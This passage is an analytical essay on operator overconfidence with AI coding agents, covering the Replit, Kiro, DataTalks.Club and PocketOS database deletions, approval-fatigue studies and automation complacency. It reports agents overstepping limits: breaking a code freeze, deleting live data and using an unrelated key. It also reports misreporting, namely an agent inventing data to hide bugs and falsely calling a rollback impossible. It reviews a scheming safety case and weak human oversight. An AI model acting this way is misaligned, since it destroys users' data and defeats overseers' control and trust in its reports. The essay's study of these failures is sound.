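That warning proved justified. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

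The 2025 trial is therefore poor evidence that today's programmers are wrong to think AI makes them faster, but better evidence that people misjudge the size of the benefit. Programmers' forecasts still have some value. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the second experiment and estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 12% on tasks where programmers had expected a substantial saving, compared with 6% across all tasks.

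People who know about the gap may also give more cautious estimates. In METR's later survey (2026), its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup for how much AI had increased the value of their work, and METR suspects that they had its earlier findings in mind. Respondents overall reported a median threefold increase in speed, but the survey covered different people and later tools, so the difference between that figure and the experimental results does not measure overconfidence.

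People can misjudge correctness as well as speed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, most participants who missed a hidden defect were still confident in their work. But all these studies measure what people believe about a model's help with a task. Much of the evidence on what operators believe about instructions and safeguards comes from accidents that the operator, the supplier or both have described publicly.

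### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He spent nine days building an app for it by "vibe coding", which means describing software in plain language and letting an AI agent write it. He used Replit, a platform that provides the agent and hosts the finished app. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the live data because Replit apps at the time used one database for both development and real customers.

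Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing without his permission. He said he gave the agent this order eleven times in capital letters. During the freeze, the agent queried the database, got empty results and ran destructive commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier state, was impossible. He believed it at first, but *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (The Register, 2025) reports that he then tried a rollback and it worked. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, stated that a rollback included database changes, but SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to that documentation.

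Lemkin had been wrong about the instruction and the safeguards. SaaStr admits that "we never thought" the development and live versions would share a database. His view of the model's competence is less clear. According to The Register, he had already caught the agent using invented data and reports to hide bugs, yet he still accepted its statement about the rollback.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live use, along with a planning-only mode for the agent. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that if he had known better how often AI makes false statements, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the agent's claim that the data was gone. By his account, knowing this would have sped up the recovery but not prevented the deletion, which depended on the shared database.

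It is not known why the agent deleted the data. The agent generated the explanation that it had "panicked", which SaaStr and much of the press repeated. But a model's answer to a question about its past behaviour is newly generated text and may not describe what caused the behaviour. SaaStr also alleges that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, but the false statement about the rollback could equally be an ordinary fabrication by a model that lacked the documentation.

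### Kiro, December 2025

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, is harder to reconstruct. The main accounts are a Financial Times report, which The Standard summarises, and Amazon's reply. An engineer had the AI agent Kiro fix a bug, and the agent deleted the environment it was working in. According to the report, which relied on people familiar with the matter, the agent itself decided to delete it.

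Kiro asks for authorisation by default. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. This is the best available evidence of what anyone at Amazon believed beforehand. Someone thought the engineer's role gave less access than it did, which is a mistake about a safeguard. There is no public record of what the engineer believed about Kiro's competence or told it to avoid.

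Amazon disputes the seriousness of the outage. It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. The Decoder reports that several Amazon employees described another incident, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

The accounts also differ slightly on the approval rules. Wang and colleagues describe two-person approval as the normal rule, whereas Amazon lists mandatory peer review for access to live systems among the safeguards it added after the outage. Both could be true if two-person approval was customary before the outage but the system did not enforce it for every role.

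Amazon attributes the outage to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". It argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same outage. The point about access controls is convincing, because Kiro's command would have failed if the role had not included the right to delete the environment. An engineer or an ordinary script with the same role could also have deleted it.

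The second part doesn't follow. The deletion would have failed if the role had been narrower. If the agent had repaired the bug without deleting anything, the excessive access would have remained a latent condition and done no harm that day. On the reported facts, the outage was a combined failure of access control and agent behavior. In its statement, Amazon did not mention what Kiro did, so it left the report's central claim unanswered.

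Amazon's argument that a person could have done the same is also weak, because what matters is how likely that was. To show that AI made no difference, Amazon would need evidence that engineers with this role delete whole environments to fix bugs about as often as Kiro does, and its statement contains none. The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" after engineers let an agent work without intervention. This is one anonymous opinion, but it suggests that some people inside the company saw the agent's independence as part of the problem.

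An undisclosed detail could still favour Amazon. If the engineer told Kiro that the environment was disposable, deleting it might have been a reasonable way to fix the bug, and the error would be mostly the engineer's.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online data engineering courses. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* is his detailed account of an accident that happened while he was using Claude Code to move another project's website to AWS. Both projects used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure such as servers and databases. Terraform lists everything it has built in a "state file".

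The agent had advised Grigorev to keep the new website separate from the existing course platform. He combined them to save $5 to $10 a month. The accident happened over about an hour on the evening of 26 February.

1. Grigorev let the agent run Terraform on a new computer. The state file was still on his old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build it all again.
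2. He noticed that the list of new resources was suspiciously long and cancelled the command. By then Terraform had created some duplicates.
3. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
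5. The agent announced that it would use the command *terraform destroy*, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev found the reasoning logical and did not stop it.

The command deleted the course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. One table held 1,943,200 rows. The command also deleted the automatic snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups. He paid for a higher level of AWS support, whose staff found a snapshot he could not see from his account. They restored the database from it 24 hours after the deletion.

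Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. On its own, that mistake would have left Grigorev with only duplicates to remove. He lost the database only because the agent also swapped the state files and he accepted its plan.

Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, notes that he covers Terraform in his own courses. He also did not trust the agent in everything, since he overruled its good advice to separate the projects before accepting its bad advice to run *terraform destroy*. Combining the projects was partly a knowing risk, because he had heard the argument against it. But he now reviews every Terraform plan, runs the commands himself, and is considering a separate account for the new project, which suggests that he had seriously underestimated the danger. He said he "over-relied" both on the agent and on backups that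 he had never fully tested.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software runs car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging system when it encountered a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, searched for a key that would allow this, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Railway, the company's cloud host, then deleted the volume, which held the live database, without asking for confirmation.

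Crane made assumptions about the model, the safety rules and the key's permissions. He stresses that PocketOS paid for what he calls the industry's best model. The company had also written safety rules for the agent, and he thought the key could only add and remove web domains. He writes that PocketOS would never have stored the key if it had known what else the key could do, so this was overconfidence rather than a risk knowingly taken.

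The written rules were also narrower than they seemed. In its later explanation, the agent quoted a rule against destructive or irreversible *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule's wording didn't cover deleting a storage volume. A careful human colleague would understand that the rule's purpose extended to databases too. Another rule, which apparently told the agent never to guess, did apply.

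Railway disputes Crane's claim that every Railway key has full powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replies that narrower keys existed and that this one had the widest scope available. He concedes that the process for creating keys did not make the right choice obvious. It is unclear whether a narrower key would have helped. Railway describes limits on where its workspace and project keys work, but does not mention a limit on the actions they allow. A key for managing a live service's domains would need access to the live project, so it might still have been able to delete the project's data.

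Early reports also described a worse recovery than later ones. Crane wrote that the backups had disappeared with the volume and that PocketOS had fallen back on a three-month-old copy. His customers spent Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Abdelwahab writes that Railway later recovered all the data, that the ordinary backups had only looked unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that the restoration itself took about an hour. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery.

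### What the operators got wrong

The table sets out the mistaken beliefs that the accounts reveal or imply.

| Incident | About the model's competence | About written instructions | About safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent knew whether recovery was possible | The agent would obey a repeated order to change nothing | Development and live versions had separate databases |
| Kiro | Not known | Not known | The engineer's role had narrower permissions |
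| DataTalks.Club | The agent had chosen a safe way to remove duplicates | The agent would delete only the duplicates | Snapshots would survive the loss of the database |
| PocketOS | A leading model would handle routine work safely | The rules would prevent destructive actions | The key could only manage domains |

All four cases involve a mistake about safeguards, but the table cannot show which mistaken belief is most common among operators. An agent can delete live data only if some safeguard is missing or weaker than it should be, so every such deletion will involve a safeguard failure.

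Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane each got their data back through a function or copy that they did not know about or thought was unavailable. They had also overestimated the safeguards they relied on. None of them accurately understood what would happen if they lost the database, and luck played a large part in their recoveries.

Each account also reflects its source's interests. Crane and Lemkin had reason to emphasise their suppliers' failings, and Amazon and Railway had reason to play down their own. Grigorev writes that the accident was his fault, so his account of what he believed is probably the most reliable, although hindsight may have made the warning signs look clearer than they were.

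### Why an instruction is a request and a permission is a limit

A model processes an instruction as text, together with the task, file contents and its own earlier output, all of which influence what it generates next. An instruction not to touch the live database makes a deletion command less likely, but it doesn't block the command if the model generates it anyway.

A permission works differently because a separate program enforces it. When a deletion command reaches a database, the server checks whether the account or key used has the right to delete, and rejects the command if it doesn't. The result is the same whether the agent misunderstood the task, ignored its rules or followed instructions from an attacker.

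Crane writes that system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives, are "advisory, not enforcing". Lemkin came to a similar conclusion. According to The Register, he wrote on 20 July that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, and that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds after he posted this. In a company with separate access rights, a manager can enforce a freeze by withdrawing the right to change the live system, whereas Lemkin's freeze was only a request to the agent.

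SecureWorld claims that the written instruction at PocketOS "did nothing". The instruction failed on that occasion, but nobody knows how often it had worked before. Instructions can have a large effect on an agent's behaviour. Qu and colleagues found that a block of text about permitted actions almost eliminated overstepping.

An instruction can greatly reduce destructive actions without eliminating them. If no agent oversteps in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Even if a good instruction reduces destructive actions to one in 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one over 1,000 tasks is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A company with many agents may run 1,000 tasks within days. Instructions are therefore adequate for preventing frequent, minor annoyances, but an operator who relies on them to prevent a rare disaster is likely to be overconfident.

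Permissions limit an agent only if the operator knows what they allow, and at PocketOS and Amazon the people responsible apparently did not. An agent can also use any key it finds, not just the one its operator meant it to use. The PocketOS agent took its key from an unrelated file. An operator who checks only the agent's official access could wrongly conclude that it cannot reach the live database.

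Permissions are also sometimes too coarse for what an operator wants. Grigorev wanted the agent to delete duplicate resources and keep the live platform, but both were in the same account. Permission to delete resources of that type would have covered both unless he had first separated or labelled them. In such cases the operator has to explain the difference in words. Requiring human approval, as Kiro does by default, can cover the remaining cases, but only if the reviewer reads each request and does not approve it out of habit.

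### Overconfidence in a laboratory's safety case

AI laboratories know their models better than any customer does, but they can also rely too heavily on a safeguard. In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

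Google DeepMind argued in part that normal oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from severely damaging a company. To do such damage under comparable oversight, a model would therefore have to conceal its actions as well as the most capable humans do, and tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found this reliance on human oversight unjustified. The safety case did not specify what the oversight would involve in practice. The reviewers also considered the comparison with employees weak. AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale than people, may all make the same error at once, and can produce more output than people can review. The people who oversee them are subject to automation bias, time pressure and fatigue from frequent alerts.

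The reviewers also gave examples of severe harm that required no concealment. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both accidents happened under ordinary human oversight. The reviewers argue that the important factors were privileged access and the failure of normal controls. The same factors were important when agents deleted databases, and none of those agents needed to deceive anyone first.

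This criticism does not prove that Google DeepMind was overconfident in the strict sense, because an unjustified belief can still be true and the review did not measure how well the company's oversight works. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with the company and tried to show that the system was unsafe. They chose this approach to offset a developer's bias toward its own product, but it also makes their review one-sided. They acknowledge that Google DeepMind had itself identified related weaknesses in the argument, and they could not establish whether the safety case influenced any decision to deploy the model or was only a research exercise.

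The reviewers also praise Google DeepMind for publishing the argument, and attribute its gaps more to the state of the field than to the company. Developers that publish no safety case avoid this kind of criticism, so the review is not evidence that Google DeepMind relies on human oversight more than its competitors do.

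## Approval without review

Many agents ask the user for permission before running a command, changing a file or connecting to an outside service. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person must approve many such requests, nearly all of them harmless.

### How approval fatigue develops

Suppose a programmer's agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 5,000 is dangerous, so a dangerous one arrives about every 25 working days. Reading a request properly takes 15 seconds and glancing at it takes two. Reading every request properly therefore takes 50 minutes a day instead of seven, or about 18 extra hours for each dangerous request. Because approving is almost always the right answer, a programmer who only glances gets the same result on the other 4,999 requests as one who reads them, and sees no sign that anything is wrong.

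Each request also interrupts other work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. One interviewee said that requests defeat the point of a faster tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another reads every request and finds it exhausting. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default, with some giving more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher because the answers were self-reported.

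People try to save their attention for the requests that matter. In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. This is sensible, but it works only if they notice at a glance that a request is unusual.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review agent actions more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the others, which was not a reliable difference. It was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. This gap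 remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The researchers suggest that informed developers may watch the agent's work instead of studying each request, so the result doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

### Requests that reviewers cannot judge

A reviewer may approve a dangerous request after giving up on reading, or may read it and still not see the danger. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found both problems among 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, typically to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it, which implies that six reports involved both problems. People post such reports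 when something goes wrong or they find a flaw, so the counts don't show which problem is more common in ordinary use.

Approval requests are often hard to judge because they show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A one-line command that runs a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Finished code can be hard to judge too. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

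More effort doesn't necessarily help such a reviewer. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, people who missed a hidden defect had often run tests and inspected the output without producing the evidence that would have exposed it. Some had misread the evidence they did produce. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that AI products and policies tell users to double-check an agent's work while giving them almost no means of doing so. Reducing the number of requests might help a tired reviewer, but it would not make a confusing request clearer.

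### The study of 1,053 testers

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the product's maker, Anthropic, describes the largest direct test of approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which ran in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approval did no damage.

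The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, an automated check that screens an agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session explains few of the misses. If testers had kept blocking 17% of the commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143 and still missed roughly 874. They may have brought a habit of quick approval from their own work, failed to understand the command or not expected any danger. Anthropic's figures do not separate these explanations. The decline may also partly reflect differences between testers. Those who click quickly get through more requests, so the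 testers who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

The testers also had no project of their own to lose, and nothing else real was at risk. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But people who know they are taking part in an evaluation may be more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect was stronger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers would protect their own live database.

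The comparison with the automated check is also incomplete because Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands each side blocked, but not how many harmless ones. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% but been useless. Data from one customer, Gusto, suggests that auto mode is more selective, since about 10% of sessions there included a blocked action. But Anthropic does not say how many of those blocks were correct.

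### How much a person adds to the automated check

Anthropic also reports that the automated check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the check allowed. The other figures in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
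| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed (5.2%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it caught (14.6%). If the two checks had been independent, testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the commands that got past the automated check were probably harder for people to recognise too. This calculation treats the 1,053 cases as separate, but Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few commands, the evidence is weaker.

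The overlap matters less here than the testers' low catch rate. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, six more than the automated check alone. If the checks had been fully independent, they would have stopped about 953, or 90.5%. In a product that used both, the person's contribution might be even smaller, because someone who knows a request has already passed a check has less reason to read it.

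### When people expect bad requests

People catch more dangerous requests when they expect them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a timed browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. About 34% of the commands were dangerous, and the game warned players about threats. Over more than 40,000 plays, they missed about a third of the dangerous commands. The catch rate was higher than in Anthropic's study, which fits the low-prevalence effect, but the two also used different commands, people and incentives.

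Players caught threats partly by blocking harmless commands as well. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. In 45% of cases, players rejected a routine command that clears old build files. A developer who did this at work would repeatedly stop the agent unnecessarily, and might soon start approving more commands.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested plain-language requests with 113 people outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions involving email, travel, shopping and private data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven.

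A second group decided on only ten of the 18 actions, including all seven unauthorised ones, because a model had already allowed the other eight. They blocked 53.9% of the unauthorised actions, so cutting the requests from 18 to 10 and raising the unauthorised share from 39% to 70% produced no visible improvement. But 18 requests are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether fewer requests would help someone who sees hundreds.

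Some approvals in Yan's experiment were also reasonable. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was unrequested but hardly dangerous. Some approvals in a third group are harder to defend. Its members set standing rules at the start, and mostly chose to have the assistant ask each time. When it asked about 56 actions that they had earlier said it should never take, they approved 24. Participants in all three groups reported a lot of control, although the third group blocked clearly fewer of the unauthorised actions than the first.

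### Approval rates and standing permissions

Anthropic reports that, in normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve individual requests by reflex.

The 97% figure is weak evidence for that. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who blocks exactly the dangerous requests approves 99.9%, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. An approval rate therefore cannot distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one, and only a test with known dangerous requests can measure how many a reviewer catches. The rejected plans show that users do push back on some questions, but a user may reject a plan because they prefer another design, which doesn't mean they would notice a dangerous step.

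Many users have also reduced the number of permission requests they receive. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a request. It also reports that 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that bypasses permission requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions began in that mode.

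Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% have one allowing any program in a language such as Python, which it considers nearly the same thing. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. Broad rules would cover about 48% of active users in the first case and 24% in the second. Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

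A user who grants a standing permission approves future requests without seeing them. A programmer who allows all Python programs in order to run a test on Monday has also allowed one that empties a folder on Friday. By then the permission is a latent condition, and reading requests more carefully won't help because none will appear.

Some standing permissions are deliberate and sensible. Salerno and colleagues interviewed people who gave blanket approval but kept credentials, sensitive code or certain commands off-limits. Others let the agent act freely inside an isolated workspace and required approval for anything beyond it. These users had decided in advance which actions needed their approval. The settings data cannot show how many of Anthropic's users had done the same and how many just wanted the requests to stop.

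### Experienced users approve and interrupt more

People who stop approving individual actions may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents and models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

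Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives this interpretation some support, since 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed.

There are other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic raises. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so new users started with manual approval whatever they preferred. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The most experienced group also used the tool unusually heavily. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing from the start to let the agent run.

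People's reasons for interrupting agents also suggest that they mostly watch for poor work rather than danger. In Anthropic's data, people interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. There is usually time to correct an agent that misunderstands a task, but the PocketOS deletion was so quick that a user watching the screen would have had little chance to stop it.

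Anthropic, using Claude to classify them, estimates that 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its public API were irreversible. For much of the rest, it could be enough for a person to watch the agent and correct its mistakes. But at that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones, such as sending an email to a customer, and a person has to intervene before those happen.

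### Anthropic's interest and its advice

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish evidence against manual approval. In its August article, the company announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and an October update extended this to most Claude apps. Anthropic also says that teams using auto mode propose about 25% more code changes.

The article also supports the switch with data from real sessions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the tester study because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share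 data, and a model graded the harm.

Independent evidence supports a more modest conclusion. People in the browser game and in Yan's experiment missed or approved a large share of unwanted actions, but a much smaller share than Anthropic's testers did. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that the check in Anthropic's study still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

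Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally. The study in which its testers caught so little did not examine that kind of review. The testers faced one unexpected request among many routine ones, in a system they had no reason to care about. A developer who sets aside ten minutes to check a change to a live database knows why they are reading, and may know whether the backup works, which they couldn't learn from the text of a command. The results neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's advice, but they are a reason not to leave a high-stakes review to a permission request in the middle of a long session.

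## Weak monitoring

Programmers who stop reading an agent's requests often watch its work instead. A person can monitor a system as it acts and step in when something goes wrong, while an organisation can monitor a deployed model over days or weeks using metrics, alarms and complaints. For example, a dispatcher who sees an AI system send an ambulance the wrong way can redirect it. But only the ambulance service could discover, by comparing thousands of journeys, that routes have been two minutes slower since the last software update.

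### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why watching a machine is difficult. Bainbridge argued that once engineers have automated most of a job, people keep the tasks that nobody managed to automate and also have to monitor the machine, which is exhausting. They get little practice because the machine does the routine work, yet they must take over in rare, critical situations, when they need their skills most. She concluded that people who supervise automation need more training than those who did the work by hand.

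Suppose an AI system reconciles a company's accounts and sends an accountant only the cases it cannot resolve. An accountant who used to do all the reconciling knows which suppliers bill late and which clerk swaps digits. A successor who has seen only the unresolved cases must handle the hardest work without the knowledge that comes from doing routine reconciliations.

People who watch instead of acting can also lose *situation awareness*, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They have to make an effort to keep track of much that they would have picked up by doing the task by hand. Human-factors researchers call a person who has lost track "out of the loop". When such a person notices a failure, they must work out what the system was doing and why before they can respond. A user who looks up after an agent has run 60 commands may see an error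 message at once but need half an hour to find which command caused it.

Monitoring weakens further through automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less closely because it has worked well so far. An uneventful hour is enough to make watching seem unnecessary, whereas approval fatigue requires a stream of requests.

### The 1993 experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In the study, 40 people used a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch.

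The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants it stayed either low or high, while for others it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. The constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor, so simple trust in a good machine may not explain the result. Predictability may also have made people look less often.

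In a second comparison, where monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. The problem in the main experiment was therefore how people divided their attention between tasks, rather than their ability to spot failures. This matters for AI agents because people usually start an agent so they can do something else while it works.

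Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove complacency. A person with three tasks who checks each one as often as it deserves will still miss some failures, just as the worker in Lijo's model lets some errors through after checking for the optimal time. To show complacency, an experimenter has to establish how often people should have checked and then show that they checked less often. Counting detected failures, as the 1993 experiment did, cannot show this.

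Complacency has also been defined in a circular way. *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation Induced Complacency* (Singh, Tiwari and Singh, 2009) defines it as "inability to detect an automation malfunction". By this definition every miss is a case of complacency, so complacency can't explain the miss. The definition based on how closely a person watches avoids this problem, but it requires evidence about where the person was looking.

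The experiment's timescale is another limitation. The automation had to fail often enough for the researchers to measure detection in half-hour sessions. A coding agent may work for weeks before it does anything dangerous, and the experiment cannot show how closely people would still be monitoring it by then.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

A fatal crash in 2018 provides the missing evidence about where a person was looking. On the evening of 18 March, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software and take over in an emergency. (Investigators call her the "vehicle operator", but in the sense used above the operator was Uber.)

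The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the driver.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down |
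| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Labels her an unknown object that is standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, at first standing still and then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
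| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down, then up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer |

The software detected the woman in time but never recognized that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

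The software's response to the emergency was a separate weakness. Uber had added a one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking, and the software gave no warning during that second. After the delay, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. By then the collision was unavoidable, so the software did not brake hard even to lessen the impact. The car was still travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit the pedestrian.

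The driver was looking down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds. Phone records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction just before the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have stopped before hitting the woman by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point.

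The NTSB calls the driver's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which is plausible but hard to confirm. The show she was watching began at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so she did not gradually lose interest during that trip. If complacency is the explanation, it had developed earlier, perhaps over the 73 times she had completed the same route with the software in control. But some employees watch television at work because the job is dull and nobody checks, whether or not they trust the equipment. Video of her first trips might have distinguished the two explanations, because a driver who became complacent would have been attentive at first.

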